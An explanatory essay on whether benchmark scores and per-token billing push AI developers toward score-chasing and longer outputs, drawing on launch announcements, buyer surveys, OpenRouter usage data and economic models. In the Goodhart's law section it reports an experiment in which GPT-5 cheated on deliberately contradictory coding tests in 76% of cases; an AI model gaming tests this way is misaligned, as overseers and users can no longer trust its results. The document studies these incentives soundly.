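# Commercial incentives behind AI benchmark scores and usage volume

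## What is the argument about scores, usage and money?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, publicly compare their products using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred software bugs to repair, with a point for each repair that passes automatic checks. Developers lead launch announcements with their best results, and independent sites sort models by score into public rankings called leaderboards. One well-known leaderboard, Arena, instead ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 critical studies and describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new models. Critics argue that high scores attract customers and investors, that heavy use brings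 in revenue, and that developers therefore neglect qualities that neither scores nor usage measure. Defenders answer that scores mostly reflect real ability, and that customers leave products that waste their money.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave three scores in its second paragraph: 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing.

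ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzle games, also tested the model. The model scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools and instructions, handles retries, and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses features of OpenAI's own service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record of a long game.

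OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote, saying that the changed settings matched real-world use better and did not target this benchmark. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex already run with these settings, which raised the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Other companies' models can also score higher with a different harness. The Strands Agents team, which develops an open-source toolkit, reported 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the team's own harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%.

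This is a fair defence of the 99.9%, but not of the comparison OpenAI printed beside it. The launch table set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for Sol, which came from the standard harness, as the technology news site TNW explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain.

Buyers could learn from the announcement that Astra was far better than its predecessor at unfamiliar puzzles, and what OpenAI charged for it. A less flattering result appeared further down, among some forty rows of results. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for the model it replaced and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

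The table gave the "maximum at any effort", the best result from several settings for how long the model reasons, but did not show what most of the scores had cost to obtain. TNW reported that Artificial Analysis found Astra 75% more expensive per task than Sol at the highest setting. Buyers also could not learn from any score how the model would do on their own files, with staff who give vague instructions and change their minds halfway. OpenAI addressed this by writing that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but the opening scores measured other things.

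### Tokens, agents and test-time compute

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and developers usually bill business customers by the token. Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 10,000 tokens of output cost 50 cents. The customer may never see most of those tokens, because current models often write long hidden reasoning before they answer. The computation a model uses on a request in this way is called test-time compute.

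Usage grows further when the model works as an agent. An agent repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or clicking a button, then reads the result and chooses the next action. A single request can lead to dozens of billed steps.

More reasoning per step does not always mean a larger bill. ARC Prize published the score and total cost of its Astra runs at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
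|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the same model scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, and its best run was also its cheapest, plausibly because better reasoning avoided wasted moves. In other cases the top score is very expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026, first of 74 on the Intelligence Index but last of 73 on cost, at $26.54 per task. Each task took 44 minutes, and the model generated 275 million tokens during the tests, compared with 72.8 million for the median model. The cost per task matters to customers, and a ranking by score leaves out both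 things that determine it, the token price and the number of tokens.

### What "one-shot" means

Much of the criticism concerns one-shot performance, meaning how well a model completes a task from a single request, without asking the user questions or being corrected. For example, when Amazon (2026) launched its Ergo model on December 1, it showed a complete chess game that Ergo had programmed from one 31-word prompt with "no human input".

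One-shot prompting is something else, an older technical term for including one worked example in the request. A third usage concerns counting. Many benchmarks report "pass@1", the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt, and an attempt by an agent may contain hundreds of steps in which it tests and repairs its own work. (ARC Prize muddies things a little more: ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "single-shot inference" for models that answer without extended reasoning.)

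The number of attempts allowed can change a score considerably. On a test of taking apart compiled software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If a model had the same chance *p* of solving every task, and its attempts were independent, it would solve a share 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ within four attempts, or about 96% for Sol. Sol's actual score is far lower, which means that its failures cluster on particular tasks and that retrying fixes few of them. A score within four attempts also requires a way to tell which attempt was right, such as a benchmark's answer key, which customers often lack.

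### The five claims

The critics' argument breaks down into five claims:

1. High scores attract customers and capital.
2. More use brings more revenue.
3. Developers therefore work to raise both scores and use.
4. Popular tests reward finishing in one attempt, without human help.
5. Qualities that the tests miss therefore get less effort.

The claims can fail separately. Claim 5, for instance, depends on both claim 3 and claim 4. If developers did not care about scores, gaps in the tests would do no harm. Trying to raise scores would benefit users if the tests covered everything they value.

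Different people make different parts of the argument, and the computer scientist Ehud Reiter makes claims 1, 3 and 5. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, he writes that vendors seem to treat benchmarks as marketing tools to raise their valuation, which rises on a good result and does not fall when "obscure academics" question it. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, he adds that leaderboard positions are worth real money, especially from investors, and that a fixation on benchmarks leaves hard-to-measure capabilities without value.

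For claim 4, Eriksson and colleagues point to a "one-time testing logic" that leaves out how models interact with people. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the related point that agent development largely measures success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treats human oversight as a separate matter.

Claim 2 comes up most among software engineers, who see the bills. One of them, writing for the software firm Quesma, typed "Hi" to 14 models working as agents in a small code project. Claude Sonnet 5 made 24 tool calls on average before finishing, and GPT-5.5 made two. Under per-token billing, a model that explores more brings in more revenue, which the engineer calls an uncomfortable incentive. The engineer does not believe that anyone pads the work deliberately, and blames tuning for leaderboards instead. The engineer also thinks competition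 and flat-rate subscriptions counteract this incentive.

The strongest form of the opposing view, which is close to that concession, is that scores mostly track quality because a model can hardly pass a good test of repairing software without being good at repairing software. On this view, business customers try several models on their own work and watch what they spend, so they drop a wasteful model whatever its rank. Consumers may not look at ranks at all. Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* suggests that most of Google's billions of users probably do not know the benchmarks exist, but do notice the products.

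Several launches of 2026 fit this view. 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, teases Gemini 4* reports that, after customer feedback, Google cut output tokens by 17% and lowered the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with finished work, such as software migrations and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and then announces a lower price.

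These launches are strong evidence against the crude version of the argument, in which developers pad outputs to increase the bill. They are weaker evidence against claim 2, because customers may hand over many more tasks if each one becomes cheaper, and revenue can then grow while tokens per task fall. Google's 17% and OpenAI's "third of the cost" also both come from test runs, so the savings are partly benchmark results, and efficiency may have become one more score to advertise.

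### Goodhart's law

The step from claim 3 to claim 5 relies on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A score can be split into two parts, *S = Q + G*, where *Q* is the ability the test is supposed to measure and *G* is everything else that raises the score, such as practice on the test's particular format. While nobody aims at the score, *G* is small and similar for everyone, so ranking by *S* gives roughly the same order as ranking by *Q*. Once money depends on *S*, a developer gains equally from a point of either kind and will buy whichever costs less. Suppose two companies start with equal models. One adds five points of ability, while the other adds two points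 of ability and six of test practice. The second company now ranks higher with the weaker model. Both models still improved, so a corrupted measure can carry information, which people often overlook when they cite the law.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues note that the problem arises whenever the measured target differs from the intended one, and training alone can cause that difference. Reiter cites a 2025 experiment in which Zhong and colleagues gave models self-contradictory coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases.

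Amazon's figures for Ergo show both the pattern and how hard it is to interpret. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company keeps out of training, Ergo scored 65.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. Tuning Ergo to the public test would produce such a reversal, but so would a difference between the two sets of tasks, and Amazon published both results itself.

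### Incentive, conduct and harm

An incentive exists if a higher score, all else equal, brings a developer more money. Good evidence would be a change in sales, usage or funding after a product's rank changed but the product stayed the same. Reiter's remark about investors is an informed judgement, not a measurement of this kind.

Conduct is how developers respond to the incentive. Evidence of it includes private trial runs from which a company publishes only the best result, training material made to resemble a test, scores that drop sharply on new questions, and testimony from staff. Motive is harder to establish. OpenAI's choice of harness raised its headline score but also matched the settings in its products, so the choice is consistent with either a wish to impress or a wish to be accurate. The mismatched comparison with Sol is stronger evidence of motive than the choice of harness.

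Chasing a score causes harm only if somebody ends up worse off than if the developer had not chased it. Examples would be a company that paid more for a higher-ranked model and got worse work from it, or users whose assistant guesses when it should ask because it was trained to complete tasks unaided. Showing that the tests don't measure a quality is not enough, because developers may work on that quality anyway when customers complain, as OpenAI seems to have done with clarifying questions. Claim 5 is about where effort goes, so testing it directly would require knowing how developers divide staff and computing power between what the benchmarks measure and what they miss.

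## Do high benchmark scores bring customers and investment?

High scores could attract customers and capital, as Claim 1 says, in several ways. Journalists may report a record score, and some readers may then try the model. Companies looking for a supplier may shortlist the leading models. Software firms may make a top model the default in a coding assistant or customer-service tool, where it reaches people who never compare models. Investors may pay more for a stake in the leading company.

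The evidence on these routes is uneven. There is little on press coverage beyond a remark in *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) that new large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, get a lot of media attention. Corporate buyers have described their shortlists in surveys, and usage records show what people did after new models came out.

### How companies choose a model

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and conversations with more than two dozen corporate buyers. Buyers increasingly used outside rankings such as Arena as a first filter, much as they use the research firm Gartner's charts when they buy ordinary software. They then ran their own tests and asked their staff. One buyer said, "It's hard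 to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback."

When buyers use scores to shortlist models, a model that misses the shortlist loses the sale however good it is, but moving from second place to first may gain nothing if the buyer tries both. The incentive to score well is therefore probably strongest for newcomers, since most large companies will try OpenAI, Google and Anthropic anyway.

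Cost and security mattered more, relative to accuracy, than they had the previous year. One buyer told Wang and colleagues that all the models now did most tasks well enough, which made price much more important. Companies still tended to pick a leading model with a strong brand for prominent or demanding applications, but cost often decided the choice for simple internal tasks.

Existing relationships also mattered. Google did better among large companies, which often already rented its cloud computers, and many information officers bought ChatGPT because their employees already knew and liked it. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the firm's next survey, of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Of the companies, 65% preferred an established supplier's product when there was one, because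 they trusted the supplier, found the product easier to connect to their systems and had less purchasing work. Microsoft led in both workplace chat and coding tools. This preference concerns finished applications more than the models inside them, but it limits how much a model's rank can matter.

The 2026 survey also supports the view that more capable models attract customers. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the sample were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then among its most advanced models, and executives named rapid gains in capability as their reason for adopting Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis. Wang and colleagues conclude that "R&D is customer acquisition". But research improves the model as well as its benchmark scores, so these customers may have been responding to improvements they noticed in their own trials.

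Both surveys have weaknesses. Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it has invested in OpenAI, and its 2026 sample was not random and may overrepresent companies that are advanced in their use of AI. Executives may also prefer to say they chose products through careful testing, which would understate how much well-known rankings influenced them. Still, other buyers have given similar accounts. A Fortune commentary (2026) on a buyer survey reports that customers wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before they committed, and that many doubted they would renew even the tools they used every day.

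Often the maker of an AI application, rather than the buyer, picks the model, or at least the default. Menlo Ventures (2025), another venture capital firm, found that companies prefer buying AI applications to building their own. In the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, more than 90% of respondents were testing outside applications for customer support. Application makers have strong reasons to follow the leaderboards, but they also have the staff to run their own tests, and their business suffers if they choose badly.

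### What happens after a new model comes out

OpenRouter resells access to hundreds of models through one connection, so its customers can switch models easily. It also publishes how many tokens each model processes per day. Fradkin collected these figures from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and dropped models created before 2024, which left 249. Fradkin then used an interrupted time series, comparing the use of three new models and their likely rivals before and after each release and attributing any break in the trend to the release. This method fails if something else of similar size happened at the same time, such as a large application joining OpenRouter.

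Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the data to December 2025 and added more releases.

| Release in 2025 | Standing at launch | Use of the new model | Use of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February | Fast and cheap, below the top scores | Soon passed every comparison model | No visible fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Among the top models, strong in coding | Rose at once | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, rival companies' models hardly moved |
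| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | Top on several benchmarks | Rose quickly, but at first stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No sudden fall, though growth of two rivals flattened |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, May | Better scores than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rose at once | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about as much, but kept many users |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August | Fast and cheap coding model | Rose sharply | No immediate fall, though Google and Anthropic lost market share |

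In these cases, top-scoring releases mostly did not draw users away from rival companies. The two Claude models drew users from earlier Claude models, and two of the biggest successes were cheap models that did not lead on scores.

In coding, too, a lower-scoring model was used more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most-used model in the two coding assistants that Fradkin examined, Cline and Roo Code, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on Aider polyglot, a coding benchmark. Gemini scored 72.9% and cost $1.25 per million input tokens, while Claude scored 60.4% without extended reasoning and cost $3. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, which was only weeks old and had started on OpenRouter as a free version with tight usage limits. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or a better fit with the coding tools.

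Buyers respond quickly to better models, but most usage goes to models well below the best. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. To see how much capability people wanted, Demirer and colleagues matched token counts to models' scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51, while those for translation averaged 0.32. Across all uses, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7.

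Fradkin also counted the models used by four applications, the two coding assistants and two apps for chatting with fictional characters, and found that each used several. These counts combine many users, however, so each user might still stick to one model. Demirer and colleagues checked this for individual companies using records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. The researchers think these companies were mostly experimenting with their other models.

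The 2026 buyer survey seems to contradict this, since 81% of its respondents used three or more model families. But the survey also counted models that companies were only testing. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so a company that bought Claude elsewhere would look loyal to OpenAI in Microsoft's records. Both results fit the idea that benchmark scores act as a first filter, where a well-known score may earn a model a trial, but most trials do not lead to heavy use.

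A few tools can shift a lot of traffic between models. In one week of April 2025, Cline's users consumed about 315 billion tokens through OpenRouter, roughly 18% of the platform's weekly total as estimated from its daily rate that month. Changing the default model in such a tool could shift more usage than a new model taking the lead on a benchmark, and both shifts would look the same in the usage figures.

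### Why expensive models keep their users

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a later study by researchers at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, used OpenRouter's records, which covered more than 100 trillion tokens but not the text of any request. It found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers paid 13 times as much per token for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and still bought about one and a half times as many Claude tokens. The researchers' explanation is that the bill is often small compared with the value of the work, as when a few dollars of tokens produce code that saves a developer an hour.

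The estimate understates how much buyers care about price, because it compares different models and better models tend to cost more. Demirer and colleagues measured this effect using open-source models, which several companies can host at different prices. When they compared all of these models with one another, a 10% lower price went with roughly 5.5% more use. When they compared the same model across hosts, it went with about 11% more use. OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers may be less sensitive to price than the second figure suggests. Differences in quality would have the opposite effect on a comparison of benchmark rank and use, making rank seem to matter more than it does.

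Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, provide a harder test of claim 1. They looked for cases where OpenRouter customers used a closed model, which only its developer and chosen partners may sell, even though an open model scored better and cost less. These cases were so common that moving the customers to the better-scoring open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Overall, closed models accounted for 80% of tokens, at about six times the price of open models.

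Customers who chose models by score and price would not behave like this, so a better score was not enough to win the sale. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand, trust or wariness of foreign models deterred customers. The open models may also have performed worse in use than on benchmarks, and customers may have found this out.

A brief lead might still pay off after it ends. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they started using a model and tracked how many stayed active. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups. The researchers argue that a model can win such loyal users only while people see it as one of the most advanced, which would make a high score at launch valuable. But they also think these users stayed because the model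 could do a job that earlier models could not, and customers can discover that without reading a leaderboard.

These OpenRouter figures cover just under 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimate. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or another developer-run app, companies that buy directly from a developer, the coding tool Cursor, and models that companies run on their own computers. OpenRouter's customers tend to be young software firms, and much of the usage is programming and role-play. Because these customers can switch easily, they should react to a new leader faster than a large company with a contract and a year of work built around one supplier. The weak response on OpenRouter therefore suggests an even weaker one among large companies. We can infer much less from it about consumers, who might install an app after seeing one headline.

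### How investors use scores

Reiter expects the reward for a high rank to come mainly from investors, and an analyst's note from June 2026 shows how they can take a score into account. In *Anthropic*, written for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) graded the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The overall grade of 8.2 out of 10 combines five grades, including a 9.0, weighted at 20%, for how durable Anthropic's advantage over competitors is.

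Rolfes's first argument for the 9.0 is that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But Rolfes then writes that "the moat is not the benchmark." Rolfes thinks the lasting advantage is the coding tool Claude Code, because customers have built it into their work. Claude Code has $2.5 billion in annual revenue and 54% of the corporate coding market. Rolfes gives benchmark leads a half-life of six to twelve months, which would shrink a 10.6-point lead to about 3 to 5 points after a year.

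The note uses the score to help support a judgement of quality, but its section on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation uses no benchmark scores. That section depends on profit margins and on whether revenue can reach at least $345 billion in 2030. Aubakirova and colleagues, two of whom work for a venture investor, advise investors to watch how many early users stay.

Investors could also be paying for capability in general, whatever the ranking. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, built an economic model of a single company that decides how much to spend on training. Each customer buys only if the AI model's quality *q* reaches a personal threshold. The highest price the company can charge for a token rises with

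*f*(*q*) = (1 − *q*^(−γ)) / γ,

where γ sets how quickly the gains from quality tail off. When γ is −1, the price customers will pay rises in a straight line with quality. When γ approaches 0, it rises only with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling adds the same fixed amount. Hao and Merrill calculate that the industry's actual growth in training spending would maximise profit only if γ were about −0.77, which is close to the straight line. Developers and their backers are spending as if customers will keep paying for almost every improvement. This is hard to square with the OpenRouter data, in which most tokens go to models well below the top. It is also an assumption about quality, which Hao and Merrill define by how well the model predicts text. The company in their model has no competitors, so it cannot gain anything from outranking them.

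Studying share prices could answer the question more directly. In an event study, researchers use the movement of the whole market to estimate how much a share would have moved on a given day, and attribute the rest to that day's news. But benchmark results usually arrive together with a new product, its price and a publicity campaign, so a jump in the share price could reflect any of these. Suitable share prices are also scarce, because Google's AI models are only part of a much larger business, and Anthropic and OpenAI only filed to go public in June 2026. The best events to study would be changes on an independent leaderboard on days when nobody launched anything.

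Stock markets seem to distinguish between kinds of AI use. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) links a stock market premium to experienced users and long prompts, but finds no such link for casual use. If investors care about serious use, benchmark scores would influence them mainly as predictors of that use.

### Separating rank from quality

Leaderboard rank may well correlate with commercial adoption, but this does not show that rank causes adoption, because several other causes of adoption also correlate with rank. Researchers sometimes treat the commercial value of rank as settled. For example, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the correlation, then studies how developers could manipulate rankings.

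Take again the split of a score *S* into real ability, *Q*, and everything else that raises it, *G*. Suppose that a model's use, *U*, depends on its score, on its ability and on a third term *D* for brand, distribution and launch publicity:

*U* = *aS* + *bQ* + *cD* = (*a* + *b*)*Q* + *aG* + *cD*

Claim 1 concerns *a*, the extra use that comes from the score itself. Suppose *a* is zero, so that no customer looks at scores, and *b* is 2. A model with ten more points of ability will score ten points higher and get 20 more units of use. A chart of scores against use will then slope upwards, just as it would if customers were reading the leaderboard.

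The effect of distribution can also be mistaken for the effect of a high benchmark score. In late November 2025, use of xAI's models on OpenRouter suddenly broadened from programming to general topics. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to some consumer apps having begun to offer an xAI model for free. If the model had also set a benchmark record that month, observers could easily have attributed the change to the record.

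To measure *a*, researchers need cases in which *G* changes while *Q* and *D* stay the same. Luck creates some of these cases, because a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of equally suitable tasks would often change the order of the models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much luck inflates the leaders' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation in the current leaders' scores.

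Researchers could collect many near-ties from independent leaderboards and compare how many customers the first-place and second-place models gained in the following weeks. If the narrow winners gained more, rank would be the likely cause. Political scientists compare the narrow winners and losers of elections in the same way. Each leaderboard would have to use the same harness and settings for every model, because a developer who can adjust them after seeing a rival's score can turn a narrow loss into a win. Extra press coverage for the winner would count as part of the effect, since coverage is one way a high score brings in money.

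In July 2026, OpenAI reported that two settings had nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. ChatGPT and Codex already used those settings, so the score rose without any change to those products. As another possible test of whether scores affect usage, OpenAI could check whether people used Sol more in ChatGPT and Codex after the report. However, the effect of one announcement about one benchmark may be too small to show up in the usage figures.

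An experiment would be more convincing. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment for their own question would give some users access to a new model and withhold it from others. That would show which older models people abandon, but it couldn't separate the effect of the new model's score from the effect of its ability. To isolate the score, a reseller such as OpenRouter could show benchmark results to a random half of its visitors and hide them from the rest, with the same models and prices for everyone. For corporate buyers, researchers could give purchasing staff identical descriptions of several models, assign the ranks at random, and then let the staff test the models themselves. This would show whether the ranks affect which models they buy or only which ones they test.

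## Do AI companies profit from longer outputs, and do they lengthen them?

According to claim 2, more use brings more revenue. Use can grow when customers give the model more tasks, presumably because they find it helpful, or when the model uses more tokens on each task, which helps customers only if the work improves. Critics worry mostly about the extra tokens per task. Whether these earn a developer anything depends on how its customers pay.

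### When an extra token makes money

Suppose a model writes 10,000 more output tokens than a task needs. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price, a customer who pays by the token pays 50 cents for them. Suppose also that generating them costs the developer 15% of that price, or 7.5 cents, a ratio close to Anthropic's average in the first half of 2026. The developer's gain or loss then looks like this:

| How the customer pays | Extra revenue | Extra profit |
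|---|---|---|
| By the token | 50 cents | 42.5 cents |
| Flat monthly subscription | None | −7.5 cents |
| Seat with metered use, within the allowance | None | −7.5 cents |
| Seat with metered use, beyond the allowance | 50 cents | 42.5 cents |
| Free, with advertising | Only from extra adverts | −7.5 cents plus that revenue |

With metered seats, an employer pays a fee for each employee's account and also pays for tokens. In some contracts, the employer pays for tokens only after an allowance runs out.

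Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for the waste. The cost of about 267 of these overlong answers would use up a $20 monthly fee. But subscriptions usually have usage limits, and long answers reach them sooner, so some subscribers will buy a bigger plan. Developers can also change the limits, and Anthropic listed such changes among the risks it disclosed to investors, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

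Advertising gives AI companies a weaker reason to lengthen answers. If advertisers pay two cents per advert, a company recovers the cost of 10,000 wasted tokens only if the user sees four more adverts. A company with a free chatbot gains more from frequent visits than from long answers.

Longer outputs can also benefit one company and hurt another. A firm that buys tokens from a model developer and sells a coding assistant for a flat fee wants short outputs. It can switch models or cap output length. Customers who buy directly from the developer can often choose a reasoning setting too, but the developer decides which setting is the default and how many tokens "high" effort uses.

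Heavy users bring in most of the money at stake. Rijo reports that employees who don't write code average under $75 a month on Claude's Enterprise plan, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Claim 2 therefore matters most for programming and for software that calls a model automatically.

### How Anthropic makes its money

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of this, or 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes predicted that Anthropic would drop subscriptions and charge everyone by usage.

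Serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in those six months, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2025, the figure was roughly 85 cents. On average, then, Anthropic made very little profit on an extra token in early 2025 and a large profit a year later. These averages mix customers who pay by the token with subscribers, so the profit on metered tokens was probably higher in both years.

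Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the prospectus, puts total computing and infrastructure costs at $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Of the six quarters Anthropic reported, that was the only one with an operating profit. Research costs don't rise when an answer gets longer, but Anthropic still has to fund them, and most of its revenue comes from metered use.

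Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay for much of it whether or not customers use it. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's contracted future revenue was about $10.8 billion in June 2026, roughly 2% of the cloud commitments. The company told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", and warned that it might have to cut token prices.

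Kahn adds that Anthropic is moving enterprise customers onto multi-year contracts, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend. These contracts weaken the incentive to lengthen outputs. If a customer has committed to spend $1 million and is on course to use $700,000 of tokens, using 10% more tokens per task will raise Anthropic's costs without raising its revenue.

So Anthropic has a strong incentive to sell more tokens. Its accounts don't show whether it has padded answers for that reason.

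### Why competition may not stop the waste

Customers might be expected to punish a wasteful provider by leaving. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show that they may stay even when they recognise the waste. In their model, providers compete for a type of task, and each chooses how much test-time compute to use on it. A provider's profit is

profit = market share × (price − cost),

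and a customer's gain is the value of the answer minus its price. A fully rational customer always picks the provider that offers the largest gain.

In their worked example, two providers, here called A and B, each charge 25% above cost. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Profit | Customer's gain | Value minus cost |
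|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low compute | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $0.0625 | $1.0875 | $1.15 |
| A, high compute | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 | $0.80 |
| B, low compute | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.125 | $0.375 | $0.50 |
| B, high compute | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $2.50 | −$10.60 | −$8.10 |

Provider A quadruples its profit by switching to high compute. The customer loses almost 54 cents but still chooses A, because B's best offer is worth only 37.5 cents. The answer is more accurate and A has not deceived anyone, but the combined gain to customer and provider (value minus cost) falls from $1.15 to $0.80, because the extra accuracy is worth 40 cents and costs 75 cents to produce.

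Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this holds generally when customers are fully rational. The strongest provider raises its compute as far as it can while still offering customers more than any rival could. A better rival would limit the waste. If B's low-compute mode were 65% accurate at the same cost, B would offer the customer 67.5 cents, and A would have to return to low compute to keep the customer.

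The result depends on the assumption that profit per answer always rises with compute. A fixed percentage markup guarantees this, because a 25% markup yields more profit on a larger cost. Under a flat fee, profit falls as compute rises. If A received $0.3125 for every answer regardless of length, it would lose $0.6875 on each high-compute answer.

The outcome would also change if A could set its price freely. In low-compute mode, A could charge up to $1.025 and still match B's offer, for a profit of about 77 cents. In high-compute mode, its profit could be at most about 42 cents. A would therefore choose low-compute mode and raise its price. The waste arises because A can profit only through a fixed markup on computation. Real developers can change their token prices, but they usually set one price per token for all tasks, while this solution requires adjusting the price for each customer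 and job.

Scarce computing capacity also weakens the incentive. Suppose A has only $1 of computing to sell and more customers than it can serve. It can sell one high-compute answer at a profit of 25 cents, or four low-compute answers at a profit of 6.25 cents each, so longer answers earn it nothing extra. But if A has already paid for the computing, as Anthropic has promised to do on a huge scale, and some of its chips are idle, an extra token costs it almost nothing and nearly the whole price is profit. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to lengthen outputs when demand falls short of the capacity they have bought.

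Artola Velasco and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating markets with real models' accuracy and token counts. One market had nine small Llama and Qwen models without extended reasoning. Their providers could generate up to 64 answers to each school mathematics problem and submit the best one. Once no provider could gain by changing its compute, the best possible total welfare was 19% higher than the market's. In another market, with three small reasoning models, the gap was only about 0.6%.

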